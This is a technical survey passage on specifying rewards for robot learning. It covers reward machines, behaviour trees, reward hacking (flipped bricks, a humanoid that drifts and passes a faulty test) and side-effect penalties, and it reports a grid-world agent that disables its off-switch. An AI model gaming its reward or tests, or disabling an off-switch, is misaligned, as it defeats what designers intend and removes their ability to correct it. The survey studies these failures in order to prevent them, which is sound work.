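For the peg task, the root is a sequence with two children. The left child is a fallback that checks whether the peg is in the hole and, if not, runs a smaller sequence that makes sure the peg is in the hand and then inserts it. The first step of that smaller sequence is another fallback, which checks whether the robot is holding the peg and grasps it if not. The right child checks whether the robot has wiped the table and wipes it if not.

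In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), an ordinary sequence resumes the child that was running on the next tick, while a *reactive* sequence first rechecks all the earlier children. If the peg slips out during insertion, a reactive tree detects that the hand is empty and returns to grasping. But rechecking needs a sensor for every condition. The camera can't see the fine dust, so the tree has to store that the robot has wiped, just as the reward machine does.

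A fallback node orders its children by preference, for instance "use the right hand, otherwise the left". *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) notes that some authors call it a priority selector, but its order differs from the priority orders in the two previous sections. The robot tries the left hand only if the right hand fails, whereas a lower subtask in a strict priority order can use any leftover freedom while the higher one is succeeding. Fallbacks are closer to Brooks's layers.

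The tree itself doesn't maximise a return. It runs actions, which can be hand-written controllers or learned policies, in the order the engineer chose. This makes its behaviour easy to follow, but it doesn't solve the hand-over problem. If the condition is "peg held", a grasp by the lower end satisfies it. The engineer has to write "peg held by the upper end", which takes the same knowledge that Dietterich's end-state rewards require. Engineers still use behaviour trees on advanced robots, including the humanoid in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which walks and handles objects.

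### What the designer has to supply

Ordering subtasks in time spares the designer from weighing them against each other, but all these methods need event detectors. Yang and colleagues describe the labelling function as a classifier of states, and on a real robot it is often a neural network that makes mistakes. If a detector wrongly reports "peg in hole" in 1% of steps, and the robot handles the peg for 50 steps, the machine moves to u₂ too early in about 39% of runs. The robot then wipes the table with the peg still in its hand and receives the full reward. Requiring three positive reports in a row would nearly eliminate the problem if the errors were independent, but errors in successive camera images rarely are. Training can make false reports more common, because a policy that triggers them receives more reward, which is a form of reward hacking.

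Some events also contain a sequence of their own. To detect "table wiped", the robot has to track which parts of the table the cloth has covered. The designer can store this record inside the detector or add machine states for it.

Every skill also needs a stop condition, and often a value for each way it can end. If the condition for ending a grasp is too strict, the robot can spend too long adjusting its grip, and if it is too loose, the robot can start the insertion with a bad grip.

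The decomposition is the largest contribution. An unnecessary order excludes good policies, so Toro Icarte and colleagues removed such orders when they converted a set of crafting tasks into reward machines. To build a bridge, their agent can collect wood and iron in either order. Omitting a necessary order is just as harmful if it lets the robot wipe before the dust falls. Researchers have also learned reward machines from data and demonstrations, and language models can now propose the steps from a written instruction. Someone still has to check the result against the task, including steps people rarely mention, such as releasing the peg before reaching for the cloth.

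## Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a robot earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, such as triggering false "peg in hole" reports. The learning algorithm may be working correctly in such cases, since the mistake is in the reward or in the sensors and software that compute it.

Researchers study reward hacking by comparing the training reward with a *true reward*, which ranks policies as the designer would. Designers rarely have a true reward written down, because if they did, they would train with it. In experiments, researchers write both rewards but train the robot only with the training reward.

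### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a training reward and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_train(π) > J_train(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Training can then move from π′ to π and register progress while the behaviour gets worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement.

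Suppose the true reward for the robot arm is 10 for arriving and −10 for hitting the cube, but an engineer trains the arm with a collision penalty of only 1.

| Policy | Training return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Round the side | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Straight through | 5.3 | −1.7 |

The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. A training penalty of 5 would rank these two policies correctly, but it would still wrongly rank pushing through above standing still, as shown earlier.

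Even a penalty of 11 fails the test. A policy that goes round the side but pushes straight through in 22.5% of runs has a true return of 3.11, slightly more than the 3.02 for always going over the top. With a penalty of 11, its return is 2.93, so the order flips. This error is harmless because it only makes the arm a little too cautious, but it still counts under the definition.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. If the set contains all policies in a finite environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both exceptions.) The proof is short when policies can remember what they did earlier:

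1. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the robot choose at the start of each run between these two, taking the best policy with probability λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest to their highest values.
3. Any other policy π ties with one of these mixtures under the training reward, at λ = α, and with one under the true reward, at λ = β.
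4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable.
5. In an unhackable pair, α and β are therefore equal for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies by this number.

A similar result holds for policies that depend only on the current state. It also holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies under the training reward, or only almost deterministic policies.

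More rewards can be unhackable when the robot chooses from a finite set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A training reward that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Designers can therefore sometimes leave things out of the reward safely, but the main theorem still applies to most robot-learning algorithms, because they search among policies that act partly at random.

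The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It even counts elaborate good behaviour that earns a low training reward and that no learner was likely to discover.

### Comparing with ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that picks out the more serious cases. The definition uses a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and has two conditions. The training reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy, and the policy with the highest training return must have a lower true return than the base policy.

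The correlation requirement rules out absurd rewards such as the negative of the true reward, which is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues but which nobody would choose as a stand-in. Average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes, because in ordinary traffic faster cars get people home sooner. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars in simulation to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the motorway but kept the drivers on the ramps from ever getting home.

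### The flipped brick and the hidden gap

Reward hacking also happens with robot arms. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for stacking, so they added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. They assumed that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper, so the software used height to detect a grasp.

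In one version, the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick raises that face even though the arm holds nothing.

To compare how the two definitions treat such a case, suppose the reward at each step is the height of the brick's bottom face in centimetres. Suppose also that a clumsy base policy holds the brick 5 cm above the table 10% of the time and leaves it on the table otherwise. Height then correlates perfectly with holding.

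| Policy | Average height (training reward) | Share of time held (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy grasping | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Flipping a 2 cm brick | 2 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues would call the rewards hackable because the order is reversed. Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, the rewards are not hackable, because the best policy lifts the brick and earns 5. However, a learner that gets stuck at flipping has still hacked the reward. If the reward were instead a fixed amount for any height above 1.5 cm, flipping would earn as much as lifting and would probably take less time. Flipping would then be the best policy, and the rewards would be hackable under both definitions.

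Popov and colleagues saw two more failures with their staged rewards. Some arms learned a grip that was useless for stacking. Others did not stack the brick, because letting go of it ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Refusing to stack was probably not the best policy under that reward. Successful arms earned over 100 in runs of 150 steps, so they must have received the stacking reward repeatedly. If an arm spent ten steps stacking without receiving either reward, it would forgo 2.5, then earn an extra 0.75 per step and break even after four steps. The arm that refused had settled on a policy that small changes made worse. A designer who sees a robot keep collecting a smaller reward may need to improve exploration as well as the reward.

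A learned reward can have the same kind of flaw. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people watch two clips of a robot and choose the better one, and software fits a reward to their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators could not judge from the video how far the hand was from the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues fixed this particular problem. A vision-language model judging the same video could make the same mistake.

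### A humanoid that passed its tests

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports less obvious cases from training a 1.91-metre humanoid. The evidence comes from one author, one simulated robot and one training seed, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

The humanoid crept forward whenever it was told to stand. Its reward for following a commanded velocity was exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the speed error in metres per second and σ = 0.5. This curve is flat at the top. When the command is to stand still, drifting at 0.2 m/s earns 0.85 of the maximum, and drifting at 0.02 m/s earns 0.998. A tenfold smaller drift therefore loses about a hundred times less reward. If drifting has any benefit that grows in proportion to speed, such as easier balance, a small enough drift always gains more than it loses.

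Bora's remedy was to add a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, applied only when the command is zero. This penalty has no flat part, so standing still is at least locally the best choice if each extra metre per second adds less than 1.5 to the rest of the reward. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The tanh term in the walking reward described earlier is also flat at the top, so a small saving in torque could outweigh the reward lost to a noticeable speed error.

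Another fault came from a missing reward term. Bora removed the penalty on the waist joint, following a set-up for a different robot, and the humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to its 45° limit on every step. No term in the reward specified the waist's position, so a slight incidental advantage was enough to push it to the limit. The policy with the twisted waist fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the corrected policy, and its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7. The two reward totals may not be strictly comparable, because the corrected reward has a term for the waist, but an engineer who read only the logs would have chosen the policy with the twisted waist. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns a reward for matching it.

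The humanoid also passed a test without learning the skill being tested. It was learning to lift one leg by following a hand-written motion, and the training software enlarged the motion whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians. The error stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 radians, so the software enlarged the motion seven times, almost as fast as its rules allowed. But the robot kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1.03 radians).

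Averaging the error hid the failure. If one of ten joints is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion, it adds only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. If the other nine joints were perfect, the test would accept an error of up to 8.3 radians in that joint, which is more than a full turn. Bora recommends testing the largest error among the joints that move and checking that the raised foot carries no weight. If every attempt passes a test, the test itself may also be faulty.

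Strictly speaking, this was not reward hacking, because the robot earned no reward for passing. No reward could have made it succeed, because in the hand-written pose its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot and it would have toppled. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration without success. After he tilted the supporting leg to shift the weight over the foot, replaying the motion was enough to keep the other foot in the air.

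### High scores on walking and scratching

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of simulated robots whose rewards came from language models, without knowing which method had produced each clip. For most clips, they judged both how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked.

Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed frantically. However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring policies looked just as unnatural. The nine cases therefore don't show that maximising the reward made the movement worse.

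Two hand-written policies are stronger evidence that the benchmark's reward does not require anything most people would call walking. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the best learned policies. Since neither policy was learned, the problem is not just that learning happened to find strange gaits.

Excessive force is harder to excuse than an odd gait, which may not matter to a designer who only wants the robot to move forward. In a simulated care task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. This happened even though the reward included terms for contact force. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences.

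The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Both knew the study's purpose, and a larger group of outsiders might have rated the borderline clips differently, but the force on the arm doesn't depend on the raters' judgment.

### Capability and sudden onset

A reward that seems safe with a weak learner may fail with a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards across four environments. Some gave the right goals the wrong relative weights, some used the wrong measure for a goal, and some measured the right thing over too narrow a range. The true return dropped in five of the nine cases. In four cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the model's capacity increased, so tests with a small model would have given little warning.

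A better policy search can also cause a sudden change. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel. The cartwheeling policy outperformed earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator.

Later work confirms that hacking persists but provides less evidence about when it begins. Laidlaw and colleagues found it in three of the environments that Pan and colleagues had used, but they compared ways of preventing it, not models of different sizes. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from many areas of machine learning recount 26 cases of unexpected behaviour, 16 of them newly documented. Dharna and colleagues conclude that large models trained on internet data have not removed such failures and can make them worse. These cases are anecdotes, so they cannot show how much more often a stronger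 model hacks its reward.

### What ordering the subtasks changes

A strict priority order has no collision penalty, so the robot can't exploit one that is set too low. In the terms used by Pan and colleagues, the order removes wrong weights between subtasks, but the measures can still be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose a force sensor in the arm's wrist detects collisions. The arm could push the cube aside with its elbow and arrive on step 50 without registering a collision. This ties with going round the side on measured collisions and earns a higher return for arriving, 6.1 instead of 4.5, so the priority order ranks it higher. A weighted sum would also rank it higher, however large the collision penalty.

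Strict priorities can also make a small error do more harm. Suppose vibration makes the sensor register an average of 0.001 false collisions per run in which the arm moves. A strict order then ranks standing still above every other policy. With a weighted sum and a penalty of 10, the false reports lower the sum by only 0.01 on average, and the arm still goes round the cube. A slack of 0.01 collisions would restore the detour under the strict order, but the arm would also use up that slack on real collisions.

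The theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies to the top subtask on its own, so that subtask's measured reward will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Results on lower subtasks cannot correct that mistake.

Ordering the subtasks also helps if the reward machine gives reward only for the finished stack, because the arm then gains nothing by holding the brick forever. Flipping the brick may falsely register as a grasp, but the arm still has to stack it to get any reward. This protection works when the last event is physically impossible without the earlier ones. It fails for the peg task, because a robot can wipe the table without having inserted the peg.

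Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward alone. Laidlaw and colleagues object that it only moves the difficulty to choosing the constraints and weights. The objection seems right about measurement, since a limit on collisions is only as reliable as the sensor that counts them.

### Preventing hacking during training

The most direct remedy is to remove the rewards that the robot exploits. Popov and colleagues did this by starting each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an existing controller, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper. A reward for the finished stack was then enough. Every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. The method needs a person or controller that can already do at least part of the task.

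Laidlaw and colleagues instead keep the faulty reward and penalise the robot for straying from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the training and true rewards under the base policy. Let G_train and G_true be a new policy's gains in return over the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. They prove that

G_true ≥ [G_train − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

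Here χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Each state and action has a ratio, the new policy's frequency divided by the base policy's. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, so identical policies have a χ² of 0.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the training return has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true return has risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen. If the robot does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

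The training method therefore subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the return. The table shows true returns in four simulated environments, with the traffic and glucose returns in thousands. The "actions" penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state, while the "states and actions" penalty also accounts for how often the policy reaches each state.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions | States and actions | Trained on true reward |
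|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. A penalty that compared only actions was not enough for glucose control, because slightly smaller insulin doses add up and eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing states as well improved results in all four environments, though only slightly in the pandemic environment.

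These results use the best penalty strength in each case, but a designer without the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. None of the four tasks involves controlling a robot's joints, and a humanoid that can't yet walk has no good base policy to stay close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also depends on having a good base policy. It proves that correcting a reward with feedback rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but this guarantees only that the best policy under the corrected reward is no worse than the reference policy.

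Opryshko and colleagues' method works without a trusted policy. When a reward differs from what the robot has learned to expect, the software trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies using the robot's current reward estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

The experiments used three simulated robots with false rewards built in. One was an arm that received a bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 frames, as if it had found a hidden button. The ordinary learner exploited the false rewards. Over ten training seeds, robots with the filter did about as well on the intended task as robots trained on the true reward. The main tests used the simulator to predict what each policy would do, and such predictions would be harder to make for a real robot.

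The filter also needs early experience without hacking, so that the robot can learn what normal rewards look like. Random movements were unlikely to trigger the bonuses, so they provided enough of this experience for these three robots. The filter would probably not have stopped Bora's humanoid from drifting, because the flat reward was there from the first step and would not have looked unusual.

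## Unintended side effects

A robot can complete its task and still break something along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Such damage is a *side effect*, an unwanted change to something the specification doesn't cover.

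In reward hacking, the robot earns its reward without doing the task as intended, like the arm that flipped a brick instead of lifting it. A robot that causes a side effect still does the task, such as delivering the box, but also does something unwanted that its reward doesn't measure. The formal definition of hackable rewards covers both, because in each the training reward ranks a worse policy above a better one. The care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm falls somewhere between the two, since its reward did include contact force.

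### Why a list of penalties is not enough

The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. Anything the penalties leave out has zero weight in the reward, so the robot will accept any amount of damage to it for a tiny gain.

Suppose a glass of water stands on the robot arm's route around the cube, and avoiding it takes one extra step. With a reward of 10 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99, arriving on step 81 instead of step 80 lowers the return by 0.045. The reward includes no penalty for knocking over the glass, so the policy with the highest return knocks it over.

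In practice, rules against side effects often come after an accident. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a software agent that writes programs for real robots and turns its mistakes into rules. After one robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning, the agent checked the area the base would sweep in every movement, which protects more than cabinets. After a Franka arm hit a camera with its elbow, the agent used only natural arm postures and kept the arm away from cameras.

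### Penalising lost options

A more general remedy is to penalise the robot's impact on its surroundings, whatever it affects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward r at each step:

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β is a weight. The weight should be high enough that the robot walks round a vase, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette.

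Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options the robot has destroyed. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y.

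For example, suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with one vase, which gives 20 states. Breaking the vase puts the ten states with an intact vase out of reach, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one still gives 0.5, and breaking both gives 0.75. The penalty grows slowly with the damage, and even a hundred broken vases would give just under 1.

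Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable returns. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses several auxiliary rewards, each with its own Q-function Qᵢ. The robot is trained on

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ is a weight. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 2 if the robot does nothing. If breaking the vase lowers the first value to 4, the total change is 6 out of 20, and with λ = 0.67 the robot loses a reward of 0.2.

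The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. A broken vase or a wedged crate interferes with many goals at once, so protecting arbitrary goals tends to protect the one the designer intended too.

The formula also penalises gains in ability. If it penalised only losses, a robot could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on makes every auxiliary goal easier to achieve. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

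Both measures protect what the robot itself can do. A robot that puts a box on a high shelf may still reach it easily even if the box's owner can't. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) therefore argues that the reward should explicitly include effects on others.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, and a bad choice creates new problems.

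| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The scene when the robot began | The robot blocks changes that others make |
| Inaction | The scene if the robot had done nothing since the start | The robot undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The scene if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage |

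Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. No action can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so a robot with the starting-state baseline takes it off the belt before it reaches the customer.

The second fault occurs when a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the robot incurs a penalty at every later step. After collecting the reward, the robot can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

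With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for each action only once, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. But if the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the robot isn't penalized for the breakage. The remedy is to compare two predicted futures, one with the robot's latest action and one without it, assuming the robot does nothing afterward.

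Doing nothing can itself be harmful. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline for measuring side effects, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. For a robot arm, "hold the current position" would usually be a better baseline than "switch off the motors", but someone has to choose the baseline for each robot and task.

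### Results in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds, with 20 random seeds for each combination. In one, taken from a collection of safety tests called *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent must push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner, while pushing it right takes longer but leaves it movable. Penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility both led the agent to take the safe route with every baseline. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state, failed because it reached its maximum whichever way the box moved.

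These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers picked the best of eight values of β using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and that a robot's designer would not have. They also used a perfect simulator for the baseline and computed reachability between all pairs of states. A seven-joint arm with only ten positions per joint has 10 million states, and therefore 100 trillion pairs.

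Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary learner wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. A version that learned without a model avoided the first two faults but still disabled the switch, because it compared effects only one step ahead.

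The weight λ also had a sharp upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced all the auxiliary Q-values to zero. This made the fraction in the formula 1, so the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never went there. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

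### Tasks about what the robot could do

Both penalties depend on what the robot could do next as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal*. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the robot can satisfy without ever going back.

A modal reward is a function R(s, a, τ), where s is the state, a is the action, and τ gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For instance, the robot could receive 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return. In a single known environment, τ is fixed, so R depends only on s and a and is an ordinary reward.

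The difficulty comes when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where one door locks behind it, and the designer penalises going through that door. In another building a different door may lock, and the same reward would then penalise a harmless route but not the door that traps the robot. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as a modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This half of the theorem is true almost by definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous when a single ordinary reward could replace it everywhere. Their stronger point is that, in practice, a designer writing the ordinary reward must work out every state from which the robot can't return, which requires detailed knowledge of the building.

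### The written reward as evidence

Impact penalties discourage changes to the environment whether or not the designer would mind them. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot considers other rewards consistent with the written one in the environment where the designer developed it.

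If the arm trained on a bench with no glasses, it would have behaved the same there whether the weight on breaking glass was −10, 0 or +10. The written reward is therefore no evidence of whether breaking glass is good or bad. An arm that plans for the worst of these possibilities will avoid a glass the first time it encounters one.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment. If there were a glass on the training bench and the designer forgot to penalise breaking it, the robot would infer that breaking glass doesn't matter. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) also say in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

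### The task first, side effects second

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), gives the assigned task priority and minimises side effects within a slack, the amount by which task performance may fall below the optimum. The designer then doesn't have to convert seconds of delay into the cost of cleaning a rug.

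Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to push a box across a room with a rug in the middle.

| Behaviour | Time used (s) | Rug squares dirtied |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 20 | 4 |
| Over one corner | 22 | 1 |
| Round the rug | 26 | 0 |
| Standing still | 60 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight over the rug. A slack of 2 seconds allows the corner route, and 6 seconds allows the clean one. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action and once without the harmful ones. Here the two solutions take 20 and 26 seconds, so the slack is 6 seconds. A robot with this slack will use all of it, even though the last 4 seconds save only one square, which the designer may not think worthwhile.

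Reversing the order makes keeping the rug clean the first subtask. Going round the rug and standing still both keep it clean, so the robot chooses by delivery time and goes round. If furniture blocks the way round, only standing still keeps the rug clean, so the robot does nothing. It may do nothing even with a clear path if the first subtask is to minimise all change, because delivering the box is a change. Allowing one dirty square gets the robot moving again, but it will then cut across the corner of the rug even when the way round is open, because that is faster.

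The better order depends on how serious the damage would be. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They contrast it with a method by Shun Zhang and colleagues, in which the robot stops work if it can't avoid side effects. Stopping makes sense if continuing would injure someone, but rarely if it would only dirty a rug. A designer could rank avoiding people above the task and keeping the rug clean below it.

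The robot also has to learn what counts as damage. In simulations on 15 × 15 grids, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for pushing a box and driving past puddles. Corrections to the agent's actions required the fewest samples, but a person had to supervise constantly. Asking about randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the damage after 500 questions. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

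These approaches all worked poorly when the agent's state left out the type of floor. The agent then received conflicting feedback about what looked like the same action, and it couldn't learn to avoid a rug it couldn't detect. In such cases it may be better for a person to change the room, for instance by rolling up the rug. This also works when every route crosses the rug.

### Harmless requests to a real arm

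Robots that follow written instructions have the same problem, because an instruction also leaves most things out. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested language models that control a robot arm by writing and running code. In some tests, a user makes an otherwise harmless request in a scene that makes it dangerous. One such task, set up both in simulation and with a real arm, is to carry a cup of water along a path that passes over a bare computer memory module.

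In simulation, the agents reached an unsafe state in 12 to 17 of the 17 tasks with harmless requests (71% to 100%). They never refused or asked for confirmation, so the remaining tasks were failed attempts. One model, GPT-6 Astra, reached an unsafe state in 12 tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 16 at its highest. Sun and Zhang built a hazard into every scene, so these rates don't indicate how often such accidents would happen in an ordinary office.

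The cup of water also shows why a penalty for actual damage can come too late. Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot to leave its bucket of water outside any room with delicate electronics, whether or not it plans to clean in there. This requirement concerns what could easily go wrong, and engineers can test whether a robot meets it without destroying anything valuable. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting in simulation and then using harmless substitutes on the real robot. If a person has to step in, the researchers should report a rescue, not an accident the robot avoided.

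## Priorities and constraints tested against weighted sums

Rietz and colleagues compared a strict priority with a plain sum on the task with the arm, the cube and the target. A simulated Panda arm received a reward of −10 at every step in which any of its joints was inside the cube. The reward for reaching rose as the hand approached the target, with a bonus of 100 for getting there. Their priority method, PSQD, steered the arm around the cube. The comparison policy, which added the Q-functions of the two subtasks and favoured actions with a high total, moved the arm straight through it.

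The sizes of the rewards may explain much of this result. If the arm collects the bonus at every step it spends at the target, arriving one step earlier adds 100 to the total reward, enough to offset the penalty for ten steps inside the volume. A designer who wanted a weighted sum to keep the arm out of the volume would have started with a much larger weight on collisions.

The comparison policy was also handicapped because the arm had learned the two Q-functions separately. One estimated returns for an arm that always avoids the volume, and the other for an arm that always heads for the target. Their sum is not the Q-function of the summed reward, and a policy trained directly on that reward might have done better. PSQD, by contrast, retrained the reaching subtask under the priority, which improved the arm's behaviour considerably. The fairest comparison is with PSQD before this retraining,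 and even then the arm stayed out of the volume. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors of the summing method don't claim it respects priorities.

### Five baselines in a navigation task

Rietz and colleagues compared PSQD with more methods in their navigation task. The agent moves one unit per step on a map 20 units wide, and it loses 5 per step until it reaches the top and between 10 and 11 per step inside the obstacle. They considered PSQD the first priority method for continuous actions, so they built the baselines themselves by adapting existing algorithms:

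- SAC and PPO, two standard algorithms, with a penalty for acting differently from a policy that had already learned to avoid the obstacle
- two methods that add the subtasks' Q-functions
- a version of PSQD that permits every action but subtracts 100 from the reward whenever the agent takes one that PSQD would forbid.

Only PSQD kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the top. It scored lower on reaching the top than some baselines because they took a shortcut through the obstacle. The lower score doesn't seem to come from poor learning, since in another test PSQD's average return after retraining matched that of a reference path planner.

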